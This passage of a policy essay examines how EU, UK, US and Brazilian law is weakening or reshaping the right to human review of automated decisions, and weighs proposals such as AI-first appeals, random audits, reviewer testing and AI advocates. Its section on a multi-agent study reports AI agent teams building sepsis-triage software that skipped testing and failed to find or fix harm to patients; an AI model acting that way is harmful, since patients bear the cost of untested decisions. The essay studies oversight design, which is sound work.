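Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier draft. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the final revisions partly to German demands for stronger protection of trade secrets. Germany still voted against the result, along with Austria and Estonia, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The German objections Rudl describes concern cookie banners and the missing impact assessment.

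Article 22 attracted much less attention. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) does not mention it, and White does not list it among the GDPR changes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. This is consistent with a mandate that kept the spring compromise on this article, but omission from news reports is weak evidence about the exact wording.

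The law has not changed yet. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that the privacy organisation noyb counted 248 from the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, that it considered harmful to privacy. A member of that group shares responsibility for the file with Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, whom Barczentewicz describes as openly sceptical of the Commission's plans for AI and sensitive data. The Commission's wording on contracts could return in the negotiations, or the recital could be dropped.

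### When asking becomes an abuse

A driver who wants to contest a suspension first has to find out how it happened. The GDPR's right of access lets people demand a copy of their data and an explanation of automated decisions. Organisations may charge a fee or refuse when a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and the Omnibus would let them do so in more cases.

The Commission proposed letting organisations treat an access request as abusive if the person made it for purposes other than protecting their data. It also proposed making abuse easier for organisations to prove. Under the first proposal, a driver's request for evidence in an employment dispute might count as abusive, even though the dispute is about what Uber did with his data.

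The Council's May text instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as sending large numbers of nearly identical requests solely to cause harm, or offering to withdraw a request in return for payment. Repeated requests are not automatically excessive. But the examples also include using a right to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" or to deliberately burden public authorities. An employer facing a lawsuit might argue that any request for evidence fits the first of these. The Brussels Times confirms that the October mandate would make unfounded or excessive requests easier to handle.

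This provision may matter more for human review than the dispute over contracts. The GDPR's rule on excessive requests covers requests under Article 22 as well as access requests, so it also governs how often someone can ask for human review. Suppose a claimant's AI agent contests every letter from the benefits office. She means no harm, and the agent is only doing what she set it up to do, but the office receives hundreds of similar requests from her and thousands more from other people. Under the May text, the office would have to show that she meant to abuse the right, which would be difficult if she barely knew what her agent was sending.

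That helps the claimant but leaves the office with an overloaded queue. A test based on intention works when an angry person writes forty letters, but it gives little guidance when an agent files the same number politely.

### Four past cases under the proposed rules

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, examined how four workplace cases might have gone under the Commission's proposed amendments. Each case had ended in enforcement or a successful legal claim. Turki describes their results for drivers at Uber and at Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company.

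In one case, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. A similar claim against Ola went to the same court in Amsterdam, and the drivers won much of what they wanted in 2023. Under the Commission's proposal, the researchers argue, the companies could have refused by saying that the drivers were gathering evidence for a labour dispute. The drivers might then have had to narrow their requests or go to court over the refusal before they could learn what to complain about. Ponce Del Castillo warned that workers might have no way to prove that their employer was monitoring them illegally.

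The other Uber case was the Amsterdam dispute over four deactivated accounts. Under the proposal, Uber could have argued that it didn't need meaningful human involvement, because automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if people could have done the work.

The exercise is useful because it replaces general warnings with specific disputes, but it is a legal argument by researchers at a trade-union institute, not a prediction of how judges would rule. It tests the Commission's text, and the Council has since changed both provisions.

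Uber might also have lost the deactivation case under the proposal. The contract exception comes with safeguards, so the company would still have owed each driver a chance to be heard by a person who could change the outcome. Turki reports that the drivers had not been heard, and that Uber had not shown its reviewers had enough information or authority. The dispute would have been about whether Uber offered a proper appeal rather than whether a human should have made the decision. That would be worse for a driver who loses his income on the day of the suspension, but not as bad as losing the whole case.

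Platform workers in the EU also have a newer protection that does not depend on Article 22. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. A company like Uber could not justify automating these decisions by arguing that it was necessary for a contract. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Shortly after lawmakers strengthened human review for these workers, the Commission proposed loosening it for everybody.

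### A duty to oversee, postponed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the organisations that supply and use high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

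High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, so the benefits office's agent would be covered. Article 14 gives the claimant no right to demand human review, but the duty applies whether or not she asks, so it also covers people who never complain.

These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses. The Commission proposed a delay in a companion to the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May, which SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents as a clearer timeline for high-risk systems. Barczentewicz gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months. According to Digital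 Policy Alert, the Council adopted the law on 29 June and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The delay leaves the duty intact, and waiting for standards is a sensible reason for it if the standards improve. A 20-hour course on AI did not fully protect doctors from automation bias, so a standard that required only training and a stop button would achieve little. A standard that required suppliers and users to measure how many planted errors overseers catch would be worth a delay of 16 months. During that time, however, agents can spread through benefit offices and personnel departments, and organisations may arrange their work around them before anyone has to show that a person can oversee that work.

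### Which promises survive

The table compares the changes. "Prohibition" means a ban on solely automated decisions that has exceptions.

| Where | Original promise | What lawmakers or governments did | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Review by a person | Repealed the words requiring a person | Review, possibly by a machine |
| US federal agencies | Opt-out and human appeal | Dropped the general opt-out | Human review "when appropriate" |
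| California | Opt-out | Let a human appeal replace it | One or the other, at the business's choice |
| Colorado | Human appeal if feasible | Postponed and rewrote the law | Human review in the 2026 text |
| United Kingdom | Prohibition | Replaced it with safeguards for most decisions | Notice, a hearing, a human and a right to contest |
| EU, Article 22 | Prohibition | Proposed an easier exception; the Council moved it to a recital | Prohibition, pending negotiations |
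| EU, AI Act | Duty to oversee high-risk systems | Postponed it by 12 to 16 months | The same duty, later |

Brazil is the only one of these jurisdictions that removed the requirement for human review entirely. Elsewhere, lawmakers mostly weakened the protections that apply before an automated decision but kept the right to appeal afterwards. Cost explains this well, because appeals are the cheapest of these protections to staff. Politics may also explain it, since a claimant who was refused makes a better news story than someone who would have preferred to avoid an automated decision.

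These examples come from places where the right was already under dispute, and they do not amount to a worldwide retreat. Other jurisdictions have adopted the right in the same period. Quebec and China both passed privacy laws in 2021 with protections against solely automated decisions. The Platform Work Directive and the Brazilian Senate's bill also point towards more human review, at least for decisions that lawmakers consider especially serious.

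Lawmakers mostly guessed at the cost of human review. Brazil's veto message included no figure for how often people request review, the Commission proposed its changes without an impact assessment, and California's regulator estimated the cost of the software developer's time but not the reviewer's.

If lawmakers guessed that appeals are cheap, they were probably right at the time, because few people appeal. That could change as AI agents start to file appeals for everyone. Human appeals would then become expensive for the same reason as the opt-out and the prohibition, and companies would have an incentive to seek limits on them next. Rules on "excessive" requests are an obvious place for those limits, because they can reduce the number of reviews without changing the article that promises human review.

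## Proposals for keeping human review workable

Limits on "excessive" requests protect reviewers from overload by turning people away. Other proposals try to keep the right usable as far more people request human review, by changing which cases reach a human reviewer, what the reviewer can do, or who pays. Hardly anyone has tested these proposals on real appeals, so most of the evidence comes from content moderation, software and medicine.

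### Guaranteed review for the most serious decisions

An institution could guarantee human review only where a mistake would do serious or irreversible harm, such as stopping someone's income, and let software reconsider everything else. Suppose 2 percent of the 10 million decisions in the cost model are this serious. Reviewing all 200,000 for half an hour each would take about 63 reviewers and would also cover claimants who never complain.

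Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a similar division, in which AI enforces the company's rules at scale and people handle the most complex and high-stakes decisions. Language models have replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and Meta says they make 13 percent fewer errors than people. The error figure comes from Meta's own tests and concerns the decisions it has handed to AI, so it can't show whether people do well on the decisions they still make. Claude Code users rejected whole plans far more often than single requests, which is some reason to expect that people would do well on them.

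The main difficulty is deciding which decisions count as serious, because the institution that sorts them usually also pays the reviewers. A monetary threshold would exclude small sums that matter a lot to poor claimants, and an agent's small choices can fall below any threshold. A better rule would start from the consequence. If someone lost their income, the reviewer would examine every earlier step that led to the loss.

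### AI review first, with a person for what remains disputed

A second AI, independent of the one that made the decision, could review every appeal first. If it upheld the refusal, the claimant could still ask for a person. Suppose 100,000 people appeal, the second AI grants 20,000 of the appeals, and half of the remaining 80,000 claimants ask for a person. The office would need about 13 reviewers instead of 31.

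It could save more by sending a case to a person only when the two AIs disagree, but then nobody would catch the mistakes they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how common these are. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of eligible people whom each AI would wrongly refuse, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share whom both would wrongly refuse is

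*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the first AI wrongly refuses 5 percent of eligible people and the second would wrongly refuse 10 percent. Out of 1,000 eligible applicants, the first refuses 50. If the two AIs' mistakes are independent, the second repeats five of those refusals. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.3, it repeats about 25, so half of the people wrongly refused would never reach a human.

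A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. Under one method of reading their judgments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Under another method, that share rose slightly. An office choosing a second AI should therefore probably care more about its accuracy than about who built it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, so sending a cheap AI's cases on to a more expensive one may add little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge.

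Song (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a small experiment with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. The mixed pair still missed more than 40 percent of the errors. It was also not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

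Dividing work among several AIs can also make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running the same model. In one task, they built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No solution could meet both the safety and cost targets, so the agents had to trade one against the other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software. Teams were less likely to test the finished system, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm they did discover. Across the five models tested, these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. On a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller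 and this explanation fitted less well.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any part of it.

The study involved only Claude models, which were building software rather than hearing appeals, but it is still a reason to be wary of a chain of AI reviewers that each check one step. A benefits office would probably do better to give a single reviewing AI the claimant's evidence, responsibility for the whole case, and the power to reopen earlier steps such as the deadline.

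AAA-ICDR, a large American arbitration body, already offers a version of AI-first decision-making. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that rest on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The AI proposes an outcome, and a human arbitrator reviews it and signs the award. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports projected times of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, and savings of at least 35 percent. But the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026), so there is no record yet of how often human arbitrators change the AI's proposals.

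### Letting the reviewer question the system during the work

Even an excellent reviewer can correct only what the procedure lets her change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses this limit with computability theory, the mathematical study of what step-by-step procedures can work out. It treats the whole process as a program that can pause and ask a question of an "oracle", an outside source of answers, which here is a person. It distinguishes three arrangements by how the person's answers can affect the result.

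- **Trivial monitoring.** The person can let the program finish or stop it. If it finishes, the result is the same whoever was watching.
- **Endpoint action.** The program does its work and then asks the person one question whose answer becomes the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction.** The program can ask any number of questions that affect the result, and uses each answer in its further work. This is a Turing reduction.

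A person who interacts with an agent during its work (involved interaction) can solve every problem she could solve by acting only at the end (endpoint action), and more. A caseworker who may only approve or block a refusal letter cannot replace it with a correct decision. If she can choose between paying and refusing, she still has to rely on a file that says "no document received". If the agent asks her about the blurred photograph when it arrives, she can prevent the mistake.

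Some of the difference is practical rather than mathematical. An agent could replace a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice at the end, but the person would have to choose from more than a million options.

The power to stop a machine can be of little use if the warning comes too late. In a fatal crash in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting them but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down, could do almost nothing in that time. Chiodo and colleagues think European and British law focuses too much on what people do at the end of the process, and they want it to encourage involved interaction.

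Chiodo and colleagues analyze what a person could correct, and take the quality of the person's answers as given. In practice, someone who answers forty questions per case will soon stop reading them. More questions also make responsibility harder to assign. It is clear who made a single final choice, but after a long exchange it may be impossible to tell which answer led to the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable.

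An office could limit both problems by having the agent ask staff only when its choice could later decide the case. If the agent asked one question in 5 percent of the 10 million cases, and each took two minutes to answer, the office would need about ten full-time staff to answer them.

### Measuring whether the reviewers succeed

READY, the framework behind the clinical audits in which Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 agent systems, evaluates the AI and its reviewers together. When the AI passes some of its cases to people, the share of correct decisions is

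share the AI decides alone × its accuracy on them + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate.

Suppose the AI decides 70 percent of cases alone and gets 95 percent of them right. Overall accuracy is 93.5 percent if human reviewers get 90 percent of the rest right, but 84.5 percent if they get only 60 percent right. An office that wrongly assumes its reviewers are good could overstate its accuracy by nine percentage points.

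Under READY, an organisation can measure the reviewers' success rate or state it as an assumption. It then tests the whole arrangement on cases it did not use in the design. To pass, the arrangement must meet the target even at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty.

In the clinical study, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would decide 90 percent of their cases correctly. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still reach the target of 76 percent correct decisions. That minimum was 67.7 percent with Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.0 percent with GPT-5.6-Luna, so a hospital whose reviewers are right 80 percent of the time could meet the target with the first system but not the second. GLM-5.2 would have missed the target even with perfect reviewers, because it sent them only 10.9 percent of its cases.

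The test needs a few hundred cases with known answers, and experienced staff may disagree about the right answers. Reviewers may also try harder when they know they are being tested, so the office would do better to mix the cases into their ordinary work. It would have to repeat the test after any major change to the agent, which could mean several times a year.

### Auditing random samples

An office cannot learn its error rate from appeals alone, so it could also have people check a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone had objected.

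Suppose the office checks 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The office can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If the sample contains three errors, the rate could be as high as 2.6 percent. At half an hour each, the checks take 150 hours and cost about $14,000 at Californian salaries. The sample can stay the same size even if the number of refusals grows a hundredfold.

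The result holds only if the auditors recognise the errors in the sample. If they catch a third of them, as the scientific reviewers did, the true error rate could still be almost 3 percent when they find none.

Small samples also often miss rare faults. In the earlier example, the benefits agent mishandled blurred photographs and wrongly stopped 10,000 payments. If it made 10 million decisions, the fault affected one in 1,000, and a random sample of 300 decisions would have a 74 percent chance of missing it. The 300 people who appealed would have revealed it. Auditing 300 decisions every month would give the office a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one such case within a year, and would take little more than one reviewer's time.

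Software can check every decision for particular faults. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether an applicant would have advanced if signals linked to protected characteristics had not lowered their score. It can send suspicious rejections to a person before they become final. The tool is useful against discrimination, but it would not detect that the agent cannot read photographs, so it does not replace random samples.

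Like appeals, audits help other people only if the office uses them to correct its rules and reopen old cases. They also give claimants no say. If auditors take one sample of 300 from 10 million decisions, a claimant has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of having her case examined.

### Staffing levels, deadlines and published results

A law could require an institution to have enough reviewers before it automates decisions, to answer requests for review within a fixed time, and to publish how often reviewers change decisions. Meeting the deadline depends on having enough reviewers, because waits grow sharply when reviewers have little spare time.

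The EU's rules for social media disputes already impose some of these duties. Independent dispute bodies have at most 90 days to decide, and platforms must publish the number of disputes, their outcomes, the median time to resolve them, and the share of decisions the platform carried out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the bodies often finish within the limit. Eder and Russo work for one of them, Berlin-based User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, though some of their figures are unflattering. The outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta. Users could not know about this difference without published figures.

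A deadline for human review needs a consequence, such as a ban on automating further decisions until the queue is back within the limit. Medicare had a 90-day limit for deciding appeals, but its average wait reached 1,217 days. Even with a consequence, an office could meet the deadline by spending 90 seconds on each case. The overturn rate would not reveal such hasty reviews, so the office would also have to publish the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends reporting how appeals change rules as well as outcomes, which would reveal whether an office keeps correcting the same mistake without changing the rule behind it.

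### Decisions that lapse if review is late

Delay currently favours the institution, since the claimant goes without money while she waits. A default rule would make delay favour the claimant instead. If nobody reviewed her case in time, either the decision against her would lapse or she would win. Which of the two happens matters for new applicants, because a lapsed refusal would still leave them without a payment, whereas someone whose existing payment had been stopped would get it back.

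Such a rule could make hiring reviewers cheaper than letting cases default. Suppose each undeserved default costs the office $500. A reviewer who costs $150,000 a year and can close 3,200 cases in that time would cover her cost by preventing 300 undeserved defaults.

Appeals Centre Europe, an EU dispute body, may decide for the user if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, and most of its decisions are defaults of this kind. Eder and colleagues report that missing information also determined 66 percent of decisions by User Rights, another EU dispute body, on restricted content that platforms were supposed to supply, nearly always in the user's favour. Losing by default has not been enough to make platforms cooperate, probably because they can ignore the result. For a default to have force in a benefits case, the claimant's payment would have to resume automatically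 on the day after the deadline.

Default decisions are risky when they affect a third person. In around 1,100 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, the Appeals Centre decided by default for the person who wanted the post removed. Someone else had written each post, and the platform had not supplied it for review. A default that released a domestic abuser would be even worse for the victim.

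AI agents could also exploit the rule by filing so many appeals that the office misses its deadlines. Applying the default only to the first appeal against each decision would limit this, though enough first appeals could still overwhelm the office.

### Reviewers outside the deciding body

A reviewer who works for the office that refused the claim may be reluctant to contradict it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a separate appeal unit inside a company, backed by an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator outside it. The EU's dispute bodies are outside the platforms but charge them for each case. Appeals Centre Europe planned to charge €95, according to ABC News' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum*, far below ADR Center's €500. If 100,000 of 10 million automated decisions were reviewed at €95 each, the reviews would cost €9.5 million, or just under one euro per automated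 decision.

Outside money can create new conflicts of interest. The centre's €15 million in start-up funding came from a trust that Meta had set up, and Compliance Week's *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns* reported criticism of this. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), explains that nobody owns the centre, that Meta had given up control of the trust's assets, and that the grant was irrevocable and could not be renewed. But a body that earns a fee per case may want to attract complainants by deciding in their favour. That incentive would be weaker if a regulator collected a levy on all automated decisions and used it to pay reviewers for their time.

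Independence alone gives a reviewer no power over the institution. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three groups that monitor online hate, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Outside reviewers also depend on the institution for its records. A tribunal that could demand the agent's logs and order a payment would protect claimants better, though it would cost more and might be slower.

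Capacity can be a problem here too. The Law Society of Ireland's *Appeals Centre to adjudicate on social-media disputes* reported that the Appeals Centre planned to start with 25 staff and grow to 40. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

### AI advocates for the people affected

If institutions use agents, the people they judge could use them too. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents that represent users' interests against those of the platforms. A claimant's agent could notice that the office had ignored her photograph, send a clearer one and appeal before the deadline. The office would then need more reviewers to handle such appeals. Evidence on whether AI help leads to better results is mixed.

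An agency could offer such help itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes an official AI that explains a refusal, says what further evidence would strengthen the case, and sets out the steps for an appeal. The paper warns that an agency might manipulate the explanations to discourage appeals, and says the AI should not advise people on whether to appeal. That would be a loss, because telling people when they have no case would save them and the reviewers a lot of time. A publicly funded advocate independent of the agency could give this advice with less risk of a conflict of interest.

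Advocates also need access to the person's account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) asks whether someone who may do something by hand in their own account may have an agent do it. Platforms have legitimate reasons to object, such as fraud and congestion, but also commercial ones. If Uber could block drivers' agents from reading their trip records, a right to an advocate would be of little use to a suspended driver.

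The advocate may also run on the same model as the office's agent and overlook the same bank letter. But an advocate that serves thousands of claimants could, with their permission, compare their refusals and show a union or regulator that blurred photographs are the common cause, which no claimant could discover alone.

### What each proposal protects and gives up

The table sets the proposals against four aims: accuracy, being heard by a person, accountability, and collective control over the institution's rules.

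| Proposal | What it protects best | What it gives up or puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed review of serious decisions | Being heard, when most is at stake | Being heard in smaller cases, and control over what counts as serious |
| AI review first | Accuracy, if the AIs make different mistakes | Being heard, if only disagreements reach a person |
| Questions during the work | Accuracy, by preventing errors early | Clear accountability |
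| Measuring reviewers' success | Accuracy, and accountability for the quality of review | Nothing directly, but it gives claimants no new power |
| Random audits | Accuracy and collective control, if rules change | Being heard |
| Staffing, deadlines and published results | Being heard in time, and accountability | Accuracy, if reviewers rush |
| Default outcomes | Accountability for delay | Accuracy, and the interests of third parties |
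| Outside reviewers | Accountability and a fair hearing | Speed, and knowledge of how the system works |
| AI advocates | Being heard, especially for people who need help | Reviewers' time, if weak appeals multiply |

Some of these proposals should be adopted together. An office that lets an AI hear appeals first should also have people audit a random sample of the cases that both AIs refused, since a mistake the two share would otherwise stay hidden. Other combinations are dangerous. AI advocates and default outcomes would each help claimants, but together they would let people win weak cases by filing more appeals than anyone could review in time.

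Collective control is the least protected. Audits, published results and advocates who pool complaints can reveal a bad rule, but none gives the people affected the power to change it. An auditor can report that the agent applied the ten-day deadline correctly in all 300 cases even if the deadline is too short.
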